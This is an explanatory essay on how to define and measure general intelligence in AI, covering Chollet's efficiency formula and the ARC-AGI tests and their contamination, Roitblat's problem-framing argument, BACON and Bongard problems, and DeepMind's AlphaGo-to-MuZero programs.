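An example from Chollet shows what makes generalization difficult. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if greater than zero", but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which should be "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. When the simplest rule from training is also good enough for the test, the difficulty is zero and success adds nothing to the score.

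Here is an invented example of the ratio at the centre of the formula. Two systems reach the same skill on a task with a shortest solution of 30 bits and a generalization difficulty of 10 bits. (All the figures share the divisor H(S), so the ratio is the same in bits as in shares.)

| System | Priors | Experience | Priors plus experience | Difficulty ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 | 20 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
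| B | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10/100 = 0.1 |

A test of skill would rate the systems equal, but on Chollet's measure A is five times as intelligent on this task. B's experience can exceed the length of the solution because B learns slowly. Information B fails to absorb is still new to B the next time, so it counts again.

The formula divides by preparation rather than subtracting it. Preparation also reduces the difficulty. If developers built 25 of the 30 bits into a system, at most 5 would be left to generalize, so the ratio could not exceed 5/25, or 0.2, even with no training. If they built in all 30, the ratio would be zero. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task barely lowers the score, however much of it there is.

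### The first two ARC puzzle sets

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), which contains 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets one more first grid and has to construct the second from scratch, including its height and width, and the answer counts only if it matches exactly.

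The test is designed to prevent developers from producing skill in either of these ways. Its puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic concepts that people have at birth or soon after: objects that persist and hold together, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They use no words, arrows or other learned symbols. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, explains that if a system had extra knowledge of the task, its score would measure "the developer's cleverness" in supplying that knowledge.

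Every puzzle also has its own rule, and people wrote most of them by hand. If a single program had generated them all, a developer could have reconstructed that program and solved the whole set. Finally, Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so nobody could write solutions to them in advance.

These precautions only partly worked. The winning entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through huge numbers of possible programs. The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and given out an estimated 10,000 scores. Each score reveals a little about the hidden puzzles, because a change that raises a program's score must help to solve some of them.

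ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format and assumes the same priors, but its puzzles combine several rules and are harder to solve by brute force. Reviewers compared the puzzles and removed overlaps wherever they judged that one program could probably solve two of them. The organisers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two had solved. Competition entries run on a server with no internet access. Commercial models run on their owners' machines, so they are tested on a separate "semi-private" set, which carries some risk of leaking.

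In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on those of ARC-AGI-2. People also need much longer for the newer puzzles, so the 50-point drop reflects greater difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, and not all of it can be attributed to preparation. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three for every type of method. They blame a shared weakness in combining rules, but admit that they can't tell how much of larger models' higher scores comes from better reasoning and how much from contact with the test data.

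### The colour code

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. Vahdati and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026. By then the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had found a sign that the scores still reflected human preparation.

People see the puzzles in colour, but a language model receives each grid as rows of digits. The Foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or give the colour for any digit, yet Deep Think's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Someone who knew the ten colours but not the code would match both digits correctly once in 90 guesses on average. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data.

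That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show how much the data helped. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the color code from ordinary web pages without anyone preparing it for the test. Knowing that 3 means green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't determine whether the leak was accidental or intentional, or measure its effect on the scores.

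More seriously, keeping the test puzzles secret may no longer be enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could get around this secrecy. A model writes and solves new puzzles in the style of the public ones, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeated enough times, this could produce millions of puzzles, some very close to the hidden ones. The winners of the 2025 competition did something similar on a smaller scale and needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on the private puzzles.

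ARC-AGI-2's designers matched the public and private test sets so closely that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. This meant that a score on one set would predict a score on the other, but it also made the public puzzles an excellent guide for anyone preparing a system for the private ones. The Foundation now advises designers to make private tasks unlike anything public, as it did for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

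The models' progress still involves more than memorisation. The Foundation grants that recent reasoning models can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from their training, and this is partly why practising on similar puzzles helps them.

### Whether anyone can measure preparation

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can run Legg and Hutter's test as they define it. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and expects people to use approximations. He says a fair comparison needs systems that can learn the same tasks, start with similar priors and reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needed less experience, and people can make this comparison without knowing the length of any program.

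Chollet suggests a way to do this with games. Developers train a system on one game, and an independent arbiter then invents variants that the developers have never seen and that require different strategies. The system's score depends on how much practice it needs on each variant. A simpler version for Dota 2 would give the system characters it had never played, which strong human players can manage at the first attempt. This is a practical but rough substitute for the formula, because counting games or examples treats them all as equally informative, and someone still has to judge how new each variant is. Chollet admits that ARC-AGI-1 had no measure of how new its tasks were either, and that nobody had established whether success on it predicts success at anything else.

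It also isn't obvious why a machine should start with human priors, the concepts of a human infant. These priors suit only some problems. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. A machine with other priors might quickly learn to solve problems that people learn slowly, and its ARC score would never show this.

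Chollet replies that every learner needs some assumptions, which is the lesson he takes from the no-free-lunch theorems, so a test can't avoid priors and should at least list them. He chose human ones because tasks that matter to people are the only scope that we can meaningfully assess, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. This is a good defence if people interpret the scores accordingly. A high score would be evidence of a human-like ability to generalize, but a low one would not prove that a system is narrow. (Whether evolution and schooling should count as preparation for the human test-takers is a separate dispute.)

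The hardest problem for this view is a large model's training data. To calculate the model's priors and experience, a tester would have to know what relevant material the data contains, and there is too much text for anyone to list it all. The Foundation noticed the colour code only because Deep Think happened to use it. Under the rules Chollet set out in 2019, a test like ARC should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Large language models have more, so on a strict reading their ARC scores can't rank them against people.

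CompressARC, a prize-winning entry from 2025, comes much closer to what those rules require. It is a tiny network that starts with random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its score is far below Deep Think's, but we know it had never practised on other puzzles, and its only priors are the ones its designers built in. It may well be a more efficient learner than Deep Think, but Chollet's rules don't allow that conclusion either, because the two systems reach such different levels of skill.

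The best reply is that new tasks can replace a list of what each system was trained on. If people invent a task after a model is finished, and it resembles nothing that was public before, the training can't have covered it. A tester can give several systems the same new tasks with the same few examples and compare the results without that list.

This controlled comparison is workable, but it removes only preparation for the particular tasks, whereas the formula also subtracts general preparation. Suppose one model was trained on most of the web and another on a single library, and both solve the same new puzzle from the same examples. They tie on the test, but the formula would give the second model a higher score if the first had gained more relevant knowledge from its training. In practice, then, the second view measures range, as the first view does, but only over tasks that nobody prepared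 for.

### Which help counts

The formula penalizes help to the extent that the help contains information about the solution. Solutions written by a programmer and knowledge built in for one task count as priors. Practice on similar puzzles counts as priors or experience, depending on when it takes place. Help during use also counts. If someone advises a system to colour the squares of the mutilated checkerboard, that advice adds to the system's experience because it is relevant new information.

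Chollet's measure barely penalizes a better general method of learning, since such a method contains little information about any one solution. He regards the strategies a mind uses to turn experience into skill as intelligence itself, so he sees no reason to correct for them. He also allows test-takers the basic concepts they are all supposed to share.

Chollet's measure also does not subtract all of the help a teacher gives. It counts the information in a lesson as experience, but not the work of choosing and ordering the lessons, and Chollet acknowledges that a better curriculum will make the same learner appear more intelligent. A skilled teacher who found the three most revealing examples could therefore raise a system's score, even though a human supplied that insight.

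Problem framing is the largest piece of human preparation that the score does not subtract. Chollet's formula takes as given the possible situations, the possible responses and the rule for scoring them. In ARC, people have already decided that the problem is a grid of symbols, the answer is another grid and only an exact match counts. Every test-taker receives the same framing, so it gives none of them an advantage and there is nothing to subtract. A system could earn a perfect score on new puzzles and still need a person to turn a leaking roof or a failing business into a problem it could work on.

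## Third view: a general system must frame its own problems

On the third view, a general system must itself turn a situation such as a leaking roof or a failing business into a solvable problem. A system that leaves this step to people is not fully general, however many correct answers it produces afterwards.

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would soon handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. Roitblat adopts that range as his definition of general intelligence. Since people apply their minds to framing problems as well as solving them, a machine that can't frame problems doesn't cover the whole range. Someone who holds the first view could accept this and add framing to the list of tasks. But Roitblat also gives a machine less credit for the tasks it completes if people framed the problems.

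Framing a problem can be much harder than solving it. Anyone who passed school algebra can calculate E from E = mc², but Einstein first had to see mass and energy as equivalent. Roitblat also mentions the flooding of Venice. Engineers could raise the city, put barriers at the entrance to the lagoon, or treat the floods as one more reason to reduce carbon in the atmosphere. Each choice leads to different calculations, and none of those calculations can determine which choice to make.

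### What people supply and what the machine adds

Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute when a language model solves a problem. They fall into four groups:

- the material: the training data, the training task, and the way of turning words into tokens (short pieces of text) and then into lists of numbers;
- the network: the number and types of layers, the connections between them, the activation functions, the number of attention heads, and the context size, which limits how much text the model can take in at once;
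- the training procedure: the regimen for each layer, the method of optimization, the measures of progress, the feedback from human raters, and the rules for applying that feedback;
- the use: the selection of problems, the prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The only entry on his list for the machine is the adjustment of parameters through gradient descent. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network responds to an input. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to each number would reduce the network's error and makes those changes.

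The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2012 that learning consists of representation, evaluation and optimization. The representation determines which kinds of answer a system can express, the evaluation scores those answers, and optimization searches for the one with the best score. According to Roitblat, people supply the representation and the evaluation, which make up most of problem framing. The machine only optimizes, which he considers a small final part of the work. He argues that no system will be general until it ends this dependence on people, its "anthropogenic debt", by creating its own representations and evaluations.

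### The Bongard problems

Roitblat's most detailed example is a set of visual puzzles that Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, devised in the 1960s. Each puzzle shows six simple drawings on the left and six on the right. The drawings on the left share a feature that those on the right lack, and the solver has to identify it. In an easy puzzle, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. The feature could be almost any visual idea, so nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

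In *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, Kharagorgiev (2018) turned these puzzles into a task that a neural network could handle. He gave his program five drawings from each side and had it sort the remaining two, instead of stating the rule in words. The program could also assume that one of the two belonged on each side.

He trained a small network on a million computer-generated images to recognise 24 kinds of shape. Then he ran the puzzle drawings through it and recorded which of 1,050 internal detectors responded to each drawing. The program looked for a detector that responded to all five drawings on one side and to none on the other. If it found several, it used one that also told the last two drawings apart. For the triangles and quadrilaterals, six detectors separated the ten drawings, but only one of them also separated the last two, and it sorted them correctly.

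The program found a usable detector for 47 of 232 puzzles and sorted the last two drawings correctly in 41 of those, or 87% of the puzzles it attempted. But the reframing had made the puzzles far easier, because the program no longer had to state a rule such as "triangles on the left", which a coin toss could not produce. It only had to place two drawings, one on each side, and a coin toss would do that correctly half the time, or on about 116 of the 232 puzzles.

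Roitblat concludes that the system's intelligence came largely from Kharagorgiev, who supplied the simplification, the representations and many other constraints. Kharagorgiev would probably accept the point about simplification, since he said that he had solved only a simplified form and that explaining the rules might be harder. The point about representations is less fair. He chose the 24 shapes and how to read the detectors, but the network developed the detectors during training, and Bongard had thought that finding good features was the main purpose of learning to recognise patterns.

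### Dreyfus and the sorting of what matters

Critics made the same complaint about much older programs. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) examined a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw that transformed expressions in formal logic. Eight of its twelve permitted operations made large changes, such as shortening "P or P" to "P", and the other four made small ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program planned by ignoring the small changes, solving the simplified problem and then filling in the details.

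A psychology book of the time described this as the machine deciding to ignore certain differences. Dreyfus replied that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made that decision themselves, by sorting the essential operations from the inessential ones before writing the program. He thought that this sorting was the insight and that the program did only the routine work that remained.

Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who surveyed early work on pattern recognition, had found a similar dependence in programs that read printed letters or Morse code. Programmers had to tell each program which features to look for. Dreyfus quotes them with approval but adds that one program was already generating and testing its own features, so he did not think this particular obstacle was permanent.

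Neural networks have since removed more of the framing that people do. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later observed that the builder of a network provides training examples but no rules derived from a theory of the subject. The 1972 argument therefore doesn't apply directly to language models, whose designers never write down which features of a sentence matter.

### BACON's ready-made data

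Choosing the data can give away as much as choosing the features. Pat Langley, Simon and two colleagues developed a program called BACON, starting in 1978, as a model of how scientists discover laws. It searched tables of numbers for combinations that stay constant. One of its successes was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The first version of the program worked from the distances and periods of three imaginary planets:

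| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

The last column is constant, which is Kepler's law. Albert Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, notes that BACON's creators admitted they had contrived the numbers to fit exactly. A later version handled approximate figures for six real planets, but people still chose which quantities to put in the table.

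The program also "rediscovered" the law of refraction. When light passes from one material into another, the ratio between the sines of its angles before and after crossing is constant. BACON's table already contained the sines, because its authors had "simply told the system to examine the sines". A later version received the lengths of two sides of a triangle instead, but dividing one by the other gives the sine.

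Early scientists had no such table. For centuries their main authority was Ptolemy, who listed angles, and Heeffer found that these angles fit the wrong law perfectly. For light passing from air into water, they satisfy

r = (33i − i²)/4,

where i is the angle of arrival in tens of degrees and r is the angle of refraction in degrees. At 50°, for example, i is 5 and the formula gives (165 − 25)/4 = 35, which is exactly Ptolemy's figure. (He had apparently adjusted his measurements to follow a regular arithmetical pattern.) A program that looked only for patterns in these data, and could fit curves of this kind, should have found Ptolemy's formula and missed the sine law. To get the right law, somebody had to distrust the table and think of trying sines.

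The program BACON found laws in data. Its developers guessed that this work might take up only 1 to 10% of a scientist's time, so by their own estimate the program modelled a small part of the job.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) used BACON as an example of a wider fault in AI. Programs started from representations that people had coded by hand, and so skipped high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data in terms of concepts. Chalmers and his co-authors argued that a separate module couldn't supply the representations later, because perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle. They described a program that built its representations while using them.

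Chalmers and colleagues made the same criticism of the Structure-Mapping Engine, which found analogies between situations that people had already described for it. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception*, defended the view that matching two situations is one general process, whatever the subject. If that view is right, engineers could build a good solver first and add a framing program later, but if Chalmers and colleagues are right, a solver that has worked only on prepared problems may need a complete redesign to handle unprepared ones.

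### From a correct answer to a general method

Someone who saw only BACON's laws or Kharagorgiev's score would not know about the human work behind them. Roitblat argues separately that a correct answer does not show that a general method produced it, just as cookies missing from a jar do not show who took them. Even if every generally intelligent system would pass a certain test, a system that passes it is not necessarily generally intelligent. Concluding that it is would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

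The philosopher Ned Block had raised the same difficulty in 1981 about Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. He argued that a machine might produce sensible replies by some means other than intelligence. Roitblat finds a newer example in WinoGrande, a test of common sense that descends from puzzles like this one: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The solver has to say who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. A program could get both versions right merely because "feared" occurs more often near "councilmen" and "advocated" near "demonstrators", even though the question seems to require some knowledge of how councils behave.

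Roitblat also imagines a way to solve Chollet's ARC puzzles without any reasoning by the machine. Developers would generate every possible grid, and people would label the ones that make sense with the transformations they could illustrate. The machine would only report the labels. This plan would not work as described, because even a 3 × 3 grid in ten colours has a billion possible patterns, and checking one every second without a break would take a person about 32 years. A partial version is realistic, though, since the winners of the 2025 competition trained their system on artificial puzzles.

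The logical point is correct, but success can be good evidence without being proof. Its strength as evidence depends on how often each rival method would pass the same test. Suppose a general method would pass a well-known test 90% of the time, and a method built specially for that test would pass 80% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the general method by 0.9/0.8, or only 1.125. If the test uses new kinds of task, which the general method would still pass 90% of the time but the special method only 5%, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18.

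On the first view, the method matters only because it helps to predict results on untested tasks. Roitblat thinks it matters in itself, because he denies that intelligence is behaviour at all. He and a defender of the first view could agree on every prediction about a system and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

### Horizontal and vertical generality

*Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds of generality that people often confuse. Horizontal generality is the ability to contribute to many different tasks, as calculators and search engines do. Vertical generality is the ability to complete a task efficiently with little outside help, as animals and plants do.

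The post defines horizontal generality as the number of tasks on a long, hypothetical list to which a system can contribute. If the list has only three tasks (inventing a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and living as a cat that catches mice and raises kittens), a calculator scores 2 and a cat scores 1. Vertical generality is the share of the thinking needed for a single task that the system can do, leaving out physical work such as pouring concrete.

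Suppose a town wants to stop a road from flooding, and the thinking has ten parts: choosing this problem over others, deciding what counts as success, working out which facts matter, collecting them, describing the road and drains in a form a computer can use, listing possible remedies, doing the arithmetic, comparing the remedies, checking the best one, and revising the plan once work begins. A calculator can do only the arithmetic, but suppose it can do so in 80 of the 100 ten-part tasks on a list. Its horizontal generality is then 80, and its vertical generality is 1/10 on each of those tasks. A flood-planning program that handles only this task, and does every part except deciding what counts as success, has a horizontal generality of 1 and a vertical generality of 9/10.

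The calculator does 80 parts in all and the planner does nine, but neither finishes a task. The planner can't choose between protecting the road and protecting the houses beside it until somebody at the council tells it which matters more. Roitblat wouldn't call the calculator general in any sense. He points out that it can solve a nearly infinite number of problems, but all of the same type.

The vertical score depends on how the tester divides the task. If the arithmetic consists of nine sums and the tester counts each as a separate part, the task has 18 parts and the calculator does half of them, although its abilities haven't changed. Weighting each part by how long it takes a person would help, but deciding what counts as success might take only a minute and still determine everything that follows. And if Chalmers and colleagues are right that perception is inseparable from the rest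 of thinking, any clean division will be somewhat artificial.

### What the list of contributions leaves out

Roitblat's count of 17 human contributions to one by the machine has the same weakness. It also mixes work that people do once with work that they repeat. Developers complete 14 of the 17 before a model receives any user's problem, and those 14 serve every problem. For example, developers don't choose a new number of layers when the next user asks about a flooded road. People can repeat only the choice of problem, the prompt and the settings each time, so the human contribution to one more problem may be small even if the original contribution was enormous.

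Roitblat could answer that some early choices frame every later problem. He complains that current models treat every problem as one of learning language patterns, and designers do decide in advance that a language model will receive a problem, such as a flooded road, as a string of tokens. But a string of tokens can hold equations, computer programs, budgets and lists of coordinates, so this decision leaves most of the framing still to do.

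The machine's side of the list has a worse fault, because gradient descent is the procedure developers use to train a model, and it reveals little about what the model has learned. A model's parameters don't change in ordinary use, so it isn't doing gradient descent when it answers a question about drains. A surgeon's brain learned by changing the connections between its cells, but we wouldn't describe an operation as adjusting those connections. The same training procedure can produce a table of memorised answers or a method that works on new cases, so it is as poor a guide to a model's method as a test score is.

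Roitblat has a stronger argument than the list. He says that models learned from text in which people had already framed and solved the problems. A model can therefore report the colouring argument for the mutilated checkerboard, but he thinks it could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. His prediction covered the models of early 2025 and those foreseeable then. Unlike the list, it can be tested, by giving newer models problems that need a framing nobody has written down.

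### People get help too

No person frames every problem unaided. Schools set the exercises, employers design the forms, and Einstein could start from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that designers put strategies into a computer only in the sense that we put into our children everything they later come up with.

Dreyfus replied that teaching a child is different, using an example from Wittgenstein. If someone points at a table and says "brown", a child who knows no language can't tell whether the word means the colour, the shape, the size or the table. Children work it out because they share an activity with the teacher and can see the point of it. The child has to work out what the teacher leaves unsaid, whereas programmers in 1972 had to spell everything out. That was a good answer then, but it is weaker now that networks learn from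 examples and also have to infer what they aren't told.

The third view is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which a general system must be able to frame a reasonable range of problems when nobody has done it already, even if people usually do. An accountant, for example, may spend all day on forms that other people designed and still go home and work out why the cellar is damp. Roitblat sets a stronger requirement that no individual could meet, which is to handle the full human range of problems, each from its inception to the checking of the answer. Humanity as a whole comes closer, since nobody outside it frames its problems, but the fair comparison would then be with a large population of machines, not one model.

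### The cat's food and the AI's electricity

Any measure of outside help needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In the comments on *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, one reader suggests that an AI that could improve its own software without human help would be vertically general. The reply is that such an AI would still depend on people for electricity and hardware. The reader answers that a cat doesn't create its own food, water or air either, but we would still call it vertically general.

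They end up roughly agreeing on a test. A resource belongs to the environment if the environment is "uncaring", meaning that it shows the system no special preference. An AI that sold its services and bought its electricity with the proceeds would then be as independent as an animal that finds its own food. (By this test, a stray cat is more vertically general than a pet.)

The test also works for most help with framing. Anyone can use a textbook on drainage, so a system that finds and applies one has done the work itself. A prompt that an engineer writes for one model and one flooded road is special treatment. But suppose an AI pays a consultant the usual rate to work out what its problem is. The consultant treats the AI like any other customer, so the environment is uncaring, but a person has done the framing. The post's definition of vertical generality handles this case better, because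 it counts only the thinking that the system can do. Electricity and cat food are not thinking, so they don't count, although working out how to get them does.

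## Does help during development count like help during use?

A cat hunts without advice, but evolution equipped it to hunt before it saw a mouse. People also come to most tasks prepared by evolution, their parents and their schools. On all three views, a machine that needed a hint in the middle of a task did not complete the task alone. The dispute is about whether help that ended before the task began should count against a machine when it doesn't count against a person.

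### Evolution, parents and schools

Preparation alone can't disqualify a machine from being general, because people also depend on help as they develop. One reader of Yudkowsky's online essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) points out that people who have never been to China know about it only from what others have said and written, and that any general AI would have to learn most things the same way. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, summarises a finding from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. On most parts of a set of tests resembling IQ tests, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees, and they do better only at learning from others. If that is right, much of human generality consists of being good at using help, and a person would not look very general without it.

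The usual reply is that human preparation does not target the test, but a developer's preparation of a model may. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation describes general intelligence as the ability to handle problems that a system "was not specifically designed or trained for". The foundation compares a model that nobody has prepared for its games with a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. That person has had years of schooling but no lessons in these games, whereas a developer can train a model on imitations of the public ones.

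This reply is sound, but it separates targeted help from untargeted help, and both people and machines can receive either kind. Students who memorise past papers have also prepared for the test, and a sensible examiner discounts their marks for the same reason. But a company that trains a model on a broad collection of text has mostly not targeted anything in particular.

The human test-taker also has an advantage that the reply leaves out. Although human abilities did not evolve for the test, its designers chose problems to fit those abilities. Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them solved it completely.

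### Withdrawing human help from the Go programs

It would help to know how well a program performs without its developers' preparation. Google's DeepMind came close to testing this between 2016 and 2019 with four game-playing programs. The first two played only Go, in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and compete for territory.

| Program | Help that people withdrew | Help that people still gave |
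|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | (starting point) | Human games, handmade features, the rules, the form of the input |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, handmade features | The rules, the form of the input, the symmetries of the board |
| AlphaZero | The symmetries, most tuning for a particular game | The rules and the form of the input for each game |
| MuZero | The rules, as a means of looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, the score, the form of the input |

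*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to judge positions. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the researchers first trained the program to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs and then had it improve by playing against itself. They also supplied handmade features, which describe a position in terms that matter to Go players. On positions it had not seen, the policy network picked the move the human had played 57.0% of the time with all the features and 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves, so most of its skill at imitation came from the games.

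AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, combined the two networks into one, started it with random settings and had it play itself. In each position, the network gives a probability for every move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. A search then looks ahead along the promising lines and arrives at better probabilities, π. When the game ends, a scoring rule gives the actual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

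(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The quantity (z − v)² falls as the predictions approach the real results, and −π · log p falls as the network's move probabilities approach those produced by the search. The remaining term penalizes large parameters. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to match. Nobody tells the program what good play looks like, but people wrote the scoring rule that z depends on.

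After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This score exaggerates the benefit of discarding human knowledge, because the new program also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 Elo points each. A player with a 200-point lead should win three games in four. AlphaGo Master offers a fairer comparison, since it had the same design but also used human games and handmade features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

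People were now supplying better knowledge of neural networks instead of knowledge of Go. This help was general rather than task-specific, since the new design came from research on recognising images, but AlphaGo Zero was still as narrow as AlphaGo.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described superhuman performance "with no human input" as a long-standing ambition. The program did not literally achieve this. Silver and his co-authors list the knowledge that someone would have to replace before it could learn another game, including the rules, the legal moves in each position, a method of scoring, the treatment of the board as a 19 × 19 image, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. All of these except the last are problem framing, so DeepMind was still framing the game for the program after it had stopped helping it play well.

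In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a slightly more general method, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. AlphaZero used none of the chess knowledge that people had built into Stockfish over decades, including rules for judging king safety and pawn structure and a book of openings.

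However, the researchers still had to prepare each game. The input for Go consisted of 17 grids of numbers, while chess needed 119 and shogi 362, with extra grids for details such as castling and captured pieces. For chess, the researchers also devised a scheme of 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves. They then trained a separate copy of the program for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on learning methods for games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but each trained copy could play only its own game.

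MuZero did without some of the framing that AlphaZero had relied on. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, which moves would then be legal, and whether the game would be over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced these uses of the rules with a network that learns to predict what matters for planning: good moves, the eventual result and any reward along the way. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method learned 57 Atari video games from screen images and outscored the previous best method in 42 of them.

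The rules were still in the software that ran the games, which gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position and the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues also used their knowledge of the rules to choose the input. They gave the network the last eight positions in Go and shogi but the last 100 in chess, so that it could predict draws correctly. But they used a single form of input for all 57 Atari games rather than devising one for each.

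### Yudkowsky's reading and Hanson's reply

AlphaGo Zero also became evidence in a long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about "foom", a sudden and enormous increase in a single AI system's abilities. Hanson thought this unlikely, partly because he expected a broadly capable system to need a lot of knowledge about each domain and many specialised parts from different companies.

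Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against the view that progress towards AGI must be slow and depend on help from many specialists. It used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, had a simpler design than its predecessor and played better. He granted that it "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that if that view were right, even a narrow program should not have advanced so quickly with so little help.

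Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thought that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that a single system built mainly from one tool was little evidence about how complicated a broad system must be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind about intelligence.

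Yudkowsky's contrast between three days and centuries compares one program with the whole of humanity. A commenter on his essay estimated that a serious player gets through about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero played roughly 110 times as many. The same commenter estimated that all players in history have played about five trillion games, about a million times AlphaGo Zero's total. The second estimate is surely too high, because it assumes that every player is a serious one. Other commenters objected that people learn more from analysing games and solving set problems than from playing many games. Still, AlphaGo Zero learned from less experience than a human player did if we include the experience of the player's teachers and their predecessors.

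Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the speed of progress, but much of their disagreement depends on how much work people must repeat for each new domain. Within games, the evidence favours Yudkowsky, since AlphaZero and MuZero soon extended nearly the same method from one game to 60. But games are unusually convenient. As another commenter observed, Go has a limited set of moves, no hidden information, no randomness and a definite winner.

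Language models partly support each side. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented that much of what Yudkowsky had written also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power beat many specialised programs. This counts against the need for specialised parts. But these models got their breadth from training on an enormous quantity of human writing, so they relied on the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

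### Knowledge and feedback for each domain

The Foundation's account of reasoning models, which are language models that work through many intermediate steps before answering, is closer to Hanson's position. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it argues that these models can automate a domain if they have absorbed enough knowledge of it and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming suits them because there is plenty of code to learn from and a computer can test the result. In other fields, people may have to collect the knowledge and build the checks. That is expensive, so the Foundation expects automation to come first to fields where the investment pays off.

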